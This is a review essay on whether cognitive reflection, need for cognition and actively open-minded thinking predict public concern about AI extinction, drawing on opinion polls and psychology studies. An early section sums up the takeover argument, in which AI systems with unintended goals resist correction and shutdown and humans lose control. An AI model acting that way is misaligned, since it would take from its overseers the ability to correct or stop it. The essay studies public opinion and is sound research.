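# Do cognitive reflection, need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking predict concern about AI risk?

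## The question and how concern about AI catastrophe is measured

Some people think artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans. Others have heard the same case and find it far-fetched. The two groups may differ in what they know or whom they trust, but also in how they think, which psychologists already have ways to measure. The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) is a short set of problems, each with a tempting wrong answer, and the score is the number a person gets right. Need for cognition (NFC) is the self-reported tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) is the self-reported belief that one should look for evidence against one's views and revise them accordingly.

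Few studies have measured cognitive reflection, need for cognition or actively open-minded thinking and also asked the same people whether AI could cause human extinction. Far more evidence exists on related questions, such as who likes AI products or who joins movements concerned about AI. "Catastrophe concern" here means the belief that AI could cause extinction or a comparable disaster, or worry about that prospect. This differs from disliking AI. An illustrator who has lost clients to image generators may hate the technology but think talk of extinction is silly, while an engineer who uses AI all day may put the chance of extinction at one in five.

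### A chain of steps towards something new

The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe has several steps. In a common version, companies build AI systems that plan and act better than people do. Some of those systems end up with goals their makers did not intend. They resist correction, because they cannot reach their goals if someone switches them off. People never regain control.

According to the online explainer *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report estimates the risk from an argument of this kind by multiplying the probabilities of its separate factors. His estimate was above 10%, and reviewers who used the same model reached different figures. Estimates can differ widely because no one can look up the right probabilities to use. For example, someone who gives each of five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened,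 gets 33%, while someone who gives each step 50% gets 3%.

People usually check a long argument by taking the outside view, which means estimating a probability from how often similar things have happened rather than from the details of the case. For AI, people disagree about what counts as similar. Comparing AI to the telephone is more reassuring than comparing it to the atomic bomb, though neither of those technologies could make its own plans.

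Concern about AI catastrophe therefore depends a good deal on how a person responds to an argument with a strange conclusion. Some people accept the conclusion, which is called argument-following here. Others take the strangeness as a sign that one of the steps is wrong, even when they cannot find which. Thinking style might predict how a person responds, since psychologists use all three measures to study analytic thinking, the deliberate reasoning that checks or overrides a first impression. But the direction of the effect would depend on that first impression. Reflection may make people more worried if their gut reaction was "that's just a film plot", and less worried if it was fear of killer robots.

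### What a correlation measures

Most of the evidence consists of correlations. A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures rise and fall together. Squaring r gives the share of variance explained, which is how much of the spread in people's answers on one measure goes with their scores on the other, if a straight line describes the relation. The last column below expresses the correlation in terms of people, assuming bell-shaped scores on both measures. With no correlation, the figure would be 50%.

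| r | Variance explained | Of those in the top half on a thinking measure, share also in the top half on concern |
|---|---|---|
| .10 | 1% | 53% |
| .20 | 4% | 56% |
| .30 | 9% | 60% |

Even a correlation of r = .30 does not predict any one person's concern well. A statistically significant correlation can be much weaker than that, because significance means only that chance alone would seldom produce so large a result. In a poll of 2,400 people, an r of .04 passes the usual significance test but explains only 0.16% of the variance.

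A correlation between cognitive reflection and concern about AI catastrophe would not show that one causes the other. Education, or years spent reading the same blogs, could raise both CRT scores and concern. The correlation also doesn't measure how concerned people are overall, and it could be zero even in a group where everyone puts the chance of extinction above 50%. If more reflective people did turn out to be more worried, that would not make extinction more likely, although their reasons might be worth examining.

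### Ways of asking

The most direct approach is to ask for a probability. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. After it adjusted the sample to match the population, the most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%, while 13% of people answered zero. A few very high answers raise the mean, and they would also have a disproportionate effect on a correlation unless the researcher used ranks.

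Other surveys ask for the probability of a slightly different outcome. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, borrowed a question from a survey of AI researchers: "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction". The question also covers a similarly lasting and severe loss of power by the human species, and it sets no date. Kestin and Soares also told respondents to assume that AI companies would go on largely unhindered. These three differences from the Rethink Priorities question make a high answer easier to give.

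The format of the answer may matter more than any of this. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to a result from the institute's survey of the public: when people gave odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. A member of the institute's staff replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. Respondents probably held neither number as a settled opinion. This makes it hard to interpret correlations between such answers and the CRT, on which people who are at ease with figures tend to score higher. If less numerate respondents write "50%" to mean "no idea", CRT scores will correlate negatively with stated probability even where nobody disagrees about AI.

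Researchers can ask about worry instead. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves and society, and estimated that 72% of US adults worried little or not at all. This question is a weak measure of concern about catastrophe because it does not mention extinction, and worry was more closely associated with expecting AI to cause net harm than with expecting it to wipe out humanity.

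Pollsters more often ask "how concerned" people are about extinction, but the answers may not measure worry. Rethink Priorities objected that respondents could be reporting how likely they think extinction is, how bad it would be, how anxious they feel, or some mixture.

Another measure of concern is agreement with a public statement. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the June 2023 survey, 59% of US adults agreed and 26% disagreed. But disagreement is a poor indicator of low concern about catastrophe. Rethink Priorities later asked a new sample for their reasons, and reported the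 results in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. Of those who disagreed, 36% said that other priorities mattered more, while only 23% denied that AI would cause extinction. Some objected to the comparison with nuclear war. In a sympathetic audience, nearly everyone may agree with the statement, which leaves little variation for a thinking style to explain. Kestin and Soares polled 89 people who came to a Harvard talk on AI extinction, and 93% agreed before the talk began.

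Finally, surveys can ask people to rank AI against other threats. The polling company YouGov (2025) asked US adults to choose from a list up to three things "most likely to cause human extinction". Nuclear war was chosen by 55%, climate change by 34% and robots or AI by 16%. Fewer people name AI when they aren't given a list. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked Britons to write down three likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years. They estimated that 9% of the public would mention AI, compared with about 17% who had picked it from a YouGov list the year before.

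Asking people to rank risks can reverse the apparent difference between groups. In the 2025 YouGov poll, 18% of Republicans chose AI, compared with 12% of Democrats. But in September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Opinion may have shifted in the year between. But Democrats were also far more likely to use one of their three choices on climate change (56% to 12%), which left them fewer choices for AI. Any thinking style associated with concern about the climate would lower AI's ranking in the same way, regardless of what people with that style believed about AI.

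Suppose one respondent answers all of these questions. She puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2% and hardly ever thinks about it. She strongly agrees with the CAIS statement, because a 2% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and she would want governments to work on any risk of that size. From a list of threats, she picks nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change, but not AI. A researcher would count her as unconcerned based on her probability estimate, but among the most concerned based on her view of the statement. If reflective people tend to reason as she does, CRT scores could correlate negatively with probability estimates and positively with agreement with the statement in the same sample, and both results would be correct.

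Real respondents also diverge, often in the other direction. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Experts can be inconsistent too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, overreliance on AI ranked eighth when the experts chose their top concerns and twentieth when they rated severity.

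### How concerned people are now

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys of Americans for Our World in Data and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% were more excited than concerned. These results describe general attitudes toward AI. The best recent figure on concern about catastrophe comes from a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, which asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Some 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned.

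Roser adds the two together and concludes that 73% of Americans believe there is such a risk. But the question was about concern rather than belief, and other wordings give a much lower number. When YouGov (2026) asked in the spring how concerned people were that AI "will cause the end of the human race", 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, 45% in all. It takes less to be concerned about what AI "could potentially" threaten than about what it "will" do, but wording may not explain the whole gap, because YouGov uses an opt-in panel and 18% of its respondents chose "not sure".

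The 73% may also partly reflect unease about AI as a whole. In March, when Quinnipiac University (2026) asked about AI in general, 80% were concerned and 38% were very concerned. Six months later, the share who were very concerned about human survival was also 38%. Two separate polls can't establish whether people answered the survival question out of general unease, but if some did, a correlation with that question would partly be a correlation with disliking AI.

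Concern about AI has also changed less than the technology has. The share of Americans who told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in 2026. YouGov found in spring 2023 that 46% were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, and found nearly the same share three years later. People outside the United States are often more optimistic. In *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, Diego-Rosell (2026) reports for Gallup that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, although worry is high in Western ones.

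### Rival predictions

One prediction is that reflective people are more concerned. On this account, the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe sounds absurd at first, and most people consider it no further. Those who enjoy working through an argument continue and find the steps harder to reject than they expected. The positive correlation should then be strongest among people who have heard the argument, and stronger for stated probabilities than for daily worry.

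The contrary prediction is that reflection correlates negatively with concern, because reflective people recognise speculative claims. A machine takeover is easy to picture, and people may mistake that ease for likelihood. Someone who habitually checks first impressions would notice how many unproven steps the takeover requires and judge it less likely.

Reflection may also make no difference to concern, because people can use it either to build the case for AI risk or to find flaws in it. In the Rethink Priorities survey, some people who rejected the CAIS statement dismissed the subject as science fiction, while others disputed a particular step in the argument, such as the respondent who wrote "AI will always rely on humans." Careful people can also fail to converge when they debate the question. In the best-known example, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger,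 Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists argue for four months with superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments on short-run questions. Neither group changed the other's views much, and the specialists remained more pessimistic about AI.

A correlation near zero would fit this last prediction, but it would fit bad measurement just as well, because nothing will correlate with answers to a question about extinction if people answer more or less at random. The spread of the answers, which a correlation doesn't show, could help to tell the two apart. If reflection drives people towards both sides, high scorers should disagree with one another more than low scorers do, with more of them at the extremes and fewer in the middle.

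## The Cognitive Reflection Test

Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball. The bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so what does the ball cost? Many people think of 10 cents at once. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair would cost $1.20. If x is the price of the ball, the bat costs x + 1.00, so:

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10
2x = 0.10
x = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents.

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, combined this problem with two others to make the CRT. In one, 5 machines need 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and the question is how long 100 machines would need to make 100 widgets. The answer is still 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but the tempting answer is 100. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and the question is when it covered half the lake.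 The answer is day 47, but many people say day 24.

Frederick gave several pieces of evidence that the wrong answer comes to mind first. People who solved the bat-and-ball problem had often written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out, while nobody had crossed out 5 cents in favour of 10. Those who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier, guessing that 92% of people would solve it, while those who had solved it guessed 62%. People did much better on a similar problem that calls for more computation, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel.

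Of the 3,428 people who took the test, most students at American universities, 33% got nothing right, 28% solved one problem, 23% solved two and 17% solved all three. Average scores ranged from 0.57 at the University of Toledo to 2.18 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where 48% of the students had a perfect score. The test can't distinguish among those with perfect scores. In a group like the MIT students, a correlation between CRT scores and concern about AI would probably be smaller than in the whole population, a problem called range restriction.

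### What goes into a score

To solve the bat-and-ball problem unaided, a person has to notice that 10 cents conflicts with the one-dollar difference, hold that answer back, and know enough arithmetic to find the right one. The usual scoring gives zero for a failure at any of these steps. A finer method counts any answer other than the tempting 10 cents as a sign of reflection, then measures how often the people who gave those answers calculated correctly. By this method, someone who answers 15 cents has shown reflection but poor arithmetic.

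People who have seen the problems before can answer correctly without reflecting. Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test*, asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks where psychologists often recruit participants, whether they recognised the three problems. At least one was familiar to 63% of workers in an ordinary sample and to 94% of those with Amazon's "Masters" certification. Hardly anyone claimed to recognise newly invented decoy problems, so the workers were probably telling the truth. In another sample of 200 workers, those who had seen at least one problem averaged 1.90 correct answers, and the rest averaged 1.29.

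Familiarity may also make the test less informative, but the evidence is weak. In the second sample, CRT scores correlated with a set of other reasoning measures at .27 among people new to all three problems and at .17 among people who knew all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Thomson and Oppenheimer went looking for fresh problems among online brain-teasers and chose four that need little arithmetic. They called the result the CRT-2.

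| Problem | Tempting answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| You overtake the runner in second place. What place are you in now? | First | Second |
| A farmer has 15 sheep, and all but 8 die. How many are left? | 7 | 8 |
| Emily is one of three sisters. The other two are April and May. What is the third one's name? | June | Emily |
| How much dirt is in a hole 3 feet deep, 3 feet wide and 3 feet long? | 27 cubic feet | None |

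Fewer of the workers had seen the CRT-2 questions before, though 17% of the ordinary sample and 29% of the Masters recognised at least one. The researchers then gave both tests to 143 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the scores correlated at .51. The CRT-2 depended less on skill with numbers (numeracy) than the original test, but still depended on it to some extent.

| Measure | Correlation with the original CRT | Correlation with the CRT-2 |
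|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | .58 | .31 |
| SAT (college entrance exam) | .59 | .38 |
| Judging an argument's logic regardless of whether its conclusion is believable | .56 | .42 |
| Need for cognition | .20 | .24 |

Men answered 66% of the questions on the original test correctly, compared with 36% for women, but the smaller gap on the CRT-2 (61% against 53%) could be due to chance. If men and women also differ in their concern about AI, the original CRT could correlate with concern for that reason alone.

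Short tests are also imprecise. Internal consistency, which measures how strongly answers to a test's problems correlate with one another and has a maximum of 1, was .62 for the original CRT in this sample and .51 for the CRT-2. At those levels, an underlying correlation of .30 with concern about AI would show up as about .24 on the first test and .21 on the second, even if the researcher had measured concern perfectly. All seven problems together reached .71, which is a good reason to use them all.

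### Numeracy and intelligence

Frederick reported correlations of .44 with the SAT and .43 with the Wonderlic, a 12-minute intelligence test for job applicants. Later studies with better measures of intelligence have found stronger links. In *What is the CRT?*, Welsh (2022) gave the seven problems to about 300 people, along with many other tests. Scores correlated at .63 with fluid ability (solving unfamiliar problems), .47 with quantitative ability and .41 with crystallized ability (mostly vocabulary in this study). Correlations with thinking style were much weaker, at .27 for actively open-minded thinking and .12 for a scale of preference for rational deliberation that resembles need for cognition.

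Otero, Salgado and Moscoso (2022) pooled the earlier research in *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities*. They found that intelligence and numerical ability together accounted for 69% of the variance in cognitive reflection, and found no evidence of a separate reflection factor. The results were similar for verbal versions of the test, so replacing the arithmetic with riddles does not separate reflection from these abilities.

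Even if the CRT mostly measures ability, its predictive power could come from reflection. *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* (Toplak, West and Stanovich, 2011) found that the CRT predicted errors of judgment even after controlling for intelligence. But *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* (Sinayev and Peters, 2015) separated reflection from calculation in people's CRT answers and found that numeric ability accounted for the test's power to predict sound decisions and better personal finances, while reflection added nothing. *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, including Frederick, 2024) showed that the CRT predicts many beliefs, preferences and judgments better than typical maths tests do, and attributes all of that advantage to reflection.

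These findings conflict less than they seem to. If ability explains 69% of cognitive reflection, the other 31% may still matter for some outcomes. Sinayev and Peters studied several outcomes involving money, where numerical skill helps, whereas Meyer and colleagues also studied beliefs, which are closer to concern about catastrophe. Reflection could therefore have its own relation to concern about AI, but researchers can't detect it with a survey that includes the CRT and no ordinary maths test.

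### Problems with no tempting answer

A more basic objection is that the tempting answers may not matter. Baron, Scott and colleagues (2015), in *Why Does the Cognitive Reflection Test (Sometimes) Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, wrote problems without them. In one, a bat and a ball cost 96 cents together and the bat costs 2 cents more than the ball. The ball costs 47 cents, and no obvious wrong answer comes to mind first. Logic problems can also have tempting answers. People tend to say that "All flowers have petals" and "Roses have petals" prove that roses are flowers, because they already believe the conclusion, but it doesn't follow. The paper also used logic problems about things people have no prior beliefs about, such as "All laloobays are rich" and "Sandy is a laloobay", from which it follows that Sandy is rich.

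The new problems, which have no tempting answer, predicted about as well as those with one. They should have predicted less if the CRT works by measuring whether people suppress a first answer. Among 104 people, scores on the two kinds correlated at .77. In another study, of 101 people, correlations between individual arithmetic problems and actively open-minded thinking ranged from .07 to .27 for problems without a tempting answer and from -.12 to .07 for those with one. Single problems give noisy results, and Baron and colleagues conclude only that the two kinds are indistinguishable.

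The evidence on moral judgment is more limited. Utilitarian choices are those with the best overall consequences, even when they break a moral rule. In the study of 104 people, making these choices correlated at .18 with scores on the problems with tempting wrong answers and at .11 with scores on the others. Utilitarian beliefs, measured by questionnaire, correlated at .03 with both. In a sample of that size, correlations this small can't show that the two kinds of problem predict moral judgment equally well.

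Baron and colleagues think the CRT measures carefulness. In their view, careful people take trouble over a problem from the start, while careless people make mistakes even on problems with no tempting wrong answer. In support, they found that people who spent longer on the problems also scored higher on actively open-minded thinking. They also cite an experiment by Thompson and Johnson in which people gave a quick answer and then a considered one. Open-minded thinkers did better on the quick answer, but they did not improve more than others on reflection.

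Other evidence suggests that carefulness doesn't fully explain CRT scores. *Slower is not always better* (2017), a study of response times, argues that lazy thinking plays only a limited role in CRT errors and that gaps in mathematical knowledge also matter. In *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026), CRT scores were unrelated to how long people took or to how diligent, perfectionist or prudent they said they were.

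The CRT therefore measures "reflection" in the sense of thinking with some care and skill, rather than a habit of overturning one's intuitions. The score also does not show what people do with the extra thought. Someone may think for a long time but look only for reasons to keep their original belief, which is why Baron and colleagues advise against using the CRT as a substitute for a measure of actively open-minded thinking.

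### Conspiracy theories and unlikely losses

People who do well on the CRT are less likely to believe conspiracy theories. *Reflective thinking predicts lower conspiracy beliefs* (Yelbuz, Madan and Alper, 2022) combined 145 samples and found an average correlation of -.19 between reflective thinking and conspiracy beliefs. Scores on the CRT and similar performance tests correlated at -.18 with a general tendency to suspect conspiracies and at -.22 with belief in particular theories. For self-report scales, the corresponding correlations were -.17 and -.15. At -.19, about 44% of people in the top half on reflection are also in the top half on conspiracy belief, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

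The correlation between high CRT scores and disbelief in conspiracy theories may not extend to the idea of an AI catastrophe. Yelbuz and colleagues suggest that reflection may foster scepticism towards dubious beliefs in general, but researchers usually pick conspiracy theories that the evidence contradicts, so disbelief counts as the right answer. Nobody knows the right answer about AI extinction. The reason for the correlation is also uncertain. When researchers timed people who strongly endorsed claims such as that global warming is a hoax, these people scored lower on the CRT than disbelievers but spent longer on it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they don't bother to think.

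CRT scores also predict some choices, and higher scorers tend to be better forecasters. One of Frederick's questions resembles a common argument about AI risk. He asked people to choose between losing $100 for certain and taking a 3% chance of losing $7,000, an average loss of $210. Among people who had solved all three problems, 72% accepted the certain loss, compared with 37% of those who had solved none. If high scorers treat AI the same way, many may resemble the respondent described earlier, who put the chance of extinction at 2% but strongly agreed with the CAIS statement. But Frederick's result comes from hypothetical choices by 125 people. When Thomson and Oppenheimer retested 11 of his gambles, choices on only one correlated significantly with scores on the original CRT.

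### Are high scorers more polarised?

Reflective people might also disagree more among themselves. The best-known evidence is a survey of 1,540 US adults about climate change, reported in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012). It measured numeracy and knowledge of science rather than cognitive reflection. Both were only weakly correlated with concern about climate change overall (-.09 and -.05). But people with egalitarian values and people with hierarchical, individualist ones disagreed most when they scored high, which the overall correlations don't show.

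In *Ideology, Motivated Reasoning, and Cognitive Reflection*, Kahan (2013) gave the CRT to 1,750 Americans as part of an experiment. Some then read that people who accept climate change score higher on the test, and others read that sceptics do. They were then asked whether the test was a good measure of open-mindedness. Both liberals and conservatives rated it more highly when the result favoured their own side, and this effect was strongest among people with high CRT scores. Kahan concluded that reflective people are better at using their reasoning to defend their group.

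Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) dispute that conclusion in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*. Liberals and conservatives usually start with different beliefs about the climate, and it is reasonable to be more suspicious of a claim that conflicts with what one already believes. In three studies that accounted for prior beliefs, political identity still affected people's reasoning, but no more strongly among cognitively sophisticated people. The effect of prior beliefs was fairly consistently stronger among them. In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) limited how much people could think by hurrying or distracting them. People with more opportunity to reason gave judgments that fitted their prior beliefs better, but their partisanship had no greater effect.

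So there is decent evidence that disagreement about the climate can be widest among capable reasoners, but much weaker evidence that they reason in order to side with their party. The second point matters more for AI, because Americans have had decades to take sides on the climate, while many have barely thought about AI extinction. If careful thinking mainly makes people's views more consistent with what they already believe, high scorers could still split over AI because they start with different beliefs about whether a machine can have its own goals or how well engineers can control it. Comparing Democrats with Republicans might not reveal that split.

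### What a correlation with concern could mean

The CRT does not show whether a person's first impression of AI was fear. This matters if, for example, a survey finds that CRT scores correlate at -.20 with the stated probability of extinction from AI. If the score measures the suppression of first impressions, the natural interpretation is that people who question an initial fear of AI become less worried, but this assumes that they were afraid at first. A researcher could check by asking for a quick answer, giving people time to think, and asking again.

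If the score mostly measures intelligence and numeracy, the same -.20 correlation is weak evidence about thinking style, and a plain maths test should produce much the same correlation. The correlation might also come from differences in how people use percentages, as discussed earlier. In that case, it should shrink when people report their worry in words.

Inattentive respondents could produce a negative correlation between CRT scores and estimates of AI risk. People who click at random on a scale from 0 to 100 give 50% on average, far above the median of 15% that Rethink Priorities found among US adults, and they will also do badly on the CRT. A few dozen of them in a sample would create a negative correlation even if everyone who read the question properly held the same view, so it makes sense to check for inattention before interpreting the result.

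Familiarity with the test problems would tend to push the correlation the other way. The bat-and-ball problem appears in popular books about bias, and people who read those books may also read blogs that discuss AI risk. They would know the answer is 5 cents and would have heard the case for concern. A survey can check for this with one extra question asking respondents which problems they have seen before.

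## Need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking

Psychologists measure need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking with questionnaires that, unlike the CRT, have no right or wrong answers. People rate how well each statement describes them, or how strongly they agree with it, and their score is the total or average of their ratings.

### Enjoying hard thought

In 1982 the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty published a scale to measure need for cognition. They found that high scorers enjoyed difficult mental tasks more than easy ones, while low scorers preferred the easy ones. The version most often used today dates from 1984 and has 18 statements. A six-statement version is available for surveys with limited space.

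Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, gave the 18 statements to 376 US adults. One statement is "I would prefer complex to simple problems", and another is about finding it satisfying to think hard for hours. Agreeing with other statements, such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun", lowers the score. The scale's internal consistency was .94, compared with the .62 that Thomson and Oppenheimer found for the original CRT.

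These statements measure how much people enjoy thinking, not how well they think. People who enjoy thinking do tend to be a little better at it, since their scores correlate with the CRT at roughly .20 to .30. But a correlation this small still allows for many people who enjoy thinking and reason badly, and for good reasoners who don't particularly enjoy it.

Need for cognition could affect concern about AI by influencing what people read. People who like long arguments are more likely to have read one about AI, whether or not they are better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

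### Judging other technologies

People who enjoy thinking don't seem to like or fear technology in general more than other people do. Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021), in *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, had 3,228 Swedes rate the harms and benefits of five technologies from 1 to 11 and their overall attitude from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive). Participants then completed a 30-statement need for cognition scale. The table compares the 500 lowest scorers with the 635 highest.

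| Technology | Harm to humans, low scorers | Harm to humans, high scorers | Attitude, low scorers | Attitude, high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 6.8 | 4.4 | 59 | 76 |
| Gene technology for stem cells | 6.9 | 4.7 | 55 | 66 |
| Gene technology for plant breeding | 7.0 | 5.8 | 51 | 45 |
| Food additives | 7.2 | 6.4 | 48 | 32 |
| Pesticides | 7.4 | 7.6 | 50 | 29 |

High scorers thought vaccines and stem-cell technology were much less harmful than low scorers did, and liked them more. But they were more hostile to pesticides and food additives. They thought plant breeding was less harmful too, but were still slightly more negative about it overall. It is hard to guess from these results whether high scorers worry more about AI.

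Sleboda and Lagerkvist were mainly interested in how ratings of harm and benefit were related. People often see a technology they like as both useful and safe, and one they dislike as useless and dangerous. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, because a single feeling seems to determine both judgments. The researchers expected people who enjoy thinking to be less prone to it, but found the reverse. Among high scorers, ratings of harm and benefit to humans had correlations between -.39 and -.60, depending on the technology. Among low scorers, the correlations were positive, from .34 to .44.

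The positive correlations may come from people who agree with everything. On this version of the scale, agreement raises the score for 12 statements and lowers it for 18. Someone who answers 4 out of 5 every time therefore gets:

12 × 4 + 18 × 2 = 84

That is below the low group's cut-off of about 88. The same habit would produce high ratings for both harm and benefit, and the low group's average ratings were between 6.4 and 7.5 for every technology. The need for cognition scale also came last, after 80 ratings of technologies, when some people had probably stopped paying attention.

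A survey about AI could go wrong in the same way. A person who agrees with every statement would agree that AI may cause extinction and might also get a low need for cognition score. Concern about AI and need for cognition would then correlate negatively just because some people tend to agree with statements.

The high scorers' pattern would also matter if it carried over to AI. In many arguments for catastrophe, benefit and harm grow together, since an AI that could invent medicines could probably also invent poisons. Someone who assumes that more benefit means less harm would find these arguments harder to accept the more useful they expected AI to be.

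### Fair search and fair inference

Jonathan Baron, who has also criticised the CRT's use of tempting answers, developed the idea of actively open-minded thinking in the 1980s. He divides thinking into search, in which people look for possible answers and for evidence about them, and inference, in which they decide how far the evidence supports each answer. People can be biased at both stages, looking mainly for support for the answer they already favour and then giving that support too much weight. Good thinkers, in Baron's sense, are fair to the other answers at both stages, search longer when the question is important, and are only as confident as their search warrants.

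An actively open-minded person looks for objections to their own views, rather than only listening politely when someone raises one. Someone who finds AI extinction absurd would look for the best case for it, and someone who expects it would look for the best case against it, so actively open-minded thinking does not by definition favour either view.

Keith Stanovich and Richard West turned this into a questionnaire. Their scale had 56 statements at first and 47 in a revision of 2008, according to *The Ideological Turing Test*, a 2025 paper on measuring open-mindedness. Few surveys have room for that many, so researchers have made shorter ones:

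- Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, used seven statements, which they chose to suit the general public as well as students.
- Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020), in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, used eight with 1,692 participants across three studies, and concentrated on the belief in their title.
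- Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, present a 13-statement scale after 25 years of work on the subject.

The next table sorts the seven statements, in shortened form, by what they mention. Agreement with those in italics lowers the score.

| Mentions | Statements |
|---|---|
| Evidence | People should consider evidence against their beliefs. People should revise their beliefs when they get new information or evidence. *People should stick to their beliefs even against the evidence.* *People should disregard evidence that conflicts with what they already believe.* |
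| Arguments | Letting an opposing argument convince you shows good character. |
| Other people's opinions | None |
| None of these | *It is weak to change one's mind.* *People decide best when they follow their intuition.* |

Four of the seven statements are about evidence and only one is about argument. Haran and colleagues include careful attention to other people's opinions in their description of the trait, but none of the statements covers it. Stanovich and Toplak describe a wider range of content, including alternative opinions and a willingness to leave a question open. The balance between evidence and argument matters because much of the case for AI catastrophe is argument, and a person who firmly believes in following evidence may want more evidence before accepting that case.

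Most of these statements also describe what people should do, whereas the need for cognition scale is about what the respondent enjoys. Pennycook and colleagues call such views "meta-beliefs", or beliefs about beliefs. A person could sincerely hold them but rarely act on them.

### How precise the short scales are

The short versions vary a good deal in internal consistency. It was .87 for the eight-statement version in Pennycook and colleagues' first study, and .85 for Stanovich and Toplak's 13-statement version in the survey by Lau and colleagues. Ten-statement versions based on Baron's work scored .73 in *Cognitive styles and psi* and .66 in *Susceptibility to poor arguments*. In *The role of actively open-minded thinking*, a study of opinions on genome-edited food, internal consistency was .70 in the United States and .62 in Switzerland. One statement in that study, that experts are willing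 to admit uncertainty, correlated negatively with the rest of the scale in both countries.

*Can science fiction engagement predict identification with all humanity?* reported a reliability of only .61 for the seven-statement version of the actively open-minded thinking scale. The researchers raised this to .66 by dropping two statements that fitted badly, but those two, about considering contrary evidence and revising beliefs, come closest to the definition of the trait. Agreement lowers the score on four of the five remaining statements, so the shortened scale may partly have measured a reluctance to agree with statements in general.

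If actively open-minded thinking and need for cognition each had an underlying correlation of .30 with concern about AI, the observed correlation would be about .23 for actively open-minded thinking, measured on a scale with an internal consistency of .61, and .29 for need for cognition, measured on a scale with an internal consistency of .94. Need for cognition would look like the better predictor even though the underlying correlations were equal.

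### A chance to look again

Haran and colleagues tested whether people who endorse open-minded standards act on them. In the first of three online experiments, 183 people looked for four seconds at a screen of mixed objects, such as 47 balls in four colours. They had to say which kind was most common and give a range that they were 80% sure contained the total number of objects. Before answering, they could look again as often as they liked.

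Participants looked 5.7 times on average and picked the right kind 72% of the time. Those who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking looked more often and were more accurate. The effect on accuracy was modest, with scores explaining 3% of the variance in correct choices and 8% of the variance in how often the ranges contained the true number. The extra looks seem to account for much of this effect, because with the number of looks held constant, actively open-minded thinking no longer predicted correct choices and was a weaker predictor of accurate ranges. Neither need for cognition nor the CRT predicted accuracy.

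In the second experiment, the researchers fixed the number of looks at two, five or eight for 220 new people, and open-mindedness then had no significant relation to accuracy. This is some evidence that carelessness doesn't explain the first result. Someone who rushes through a survey for 50 cents will look once and tick boxes without reading, which gives a middling score on a scale where most people score high. But careless people should also be less accurate when they can't choose how often to look, and low scorers were not clearly less accurate.

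In the third experiment, two hundred people predicted the winners of ten American football games from an unidentified past season. Before each prediction, they could ask for facts about the teams, one at a time. People who scored higher on open-mindedness asked for more facts. They also did better on the six games won by the team with the better record. The other four games were upsets, in which the facts tended to favour the losing side. In those games, people who had asked for more facts did worse (r = -.50), and open-mindedness gave no advantage.

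High scorers, then, gather more information and end up closer to the conclusion it supports, which helps only if that conclusion is correct. They may also have read more about AI extinction, which could raise or lower their concern, depending on what they found.

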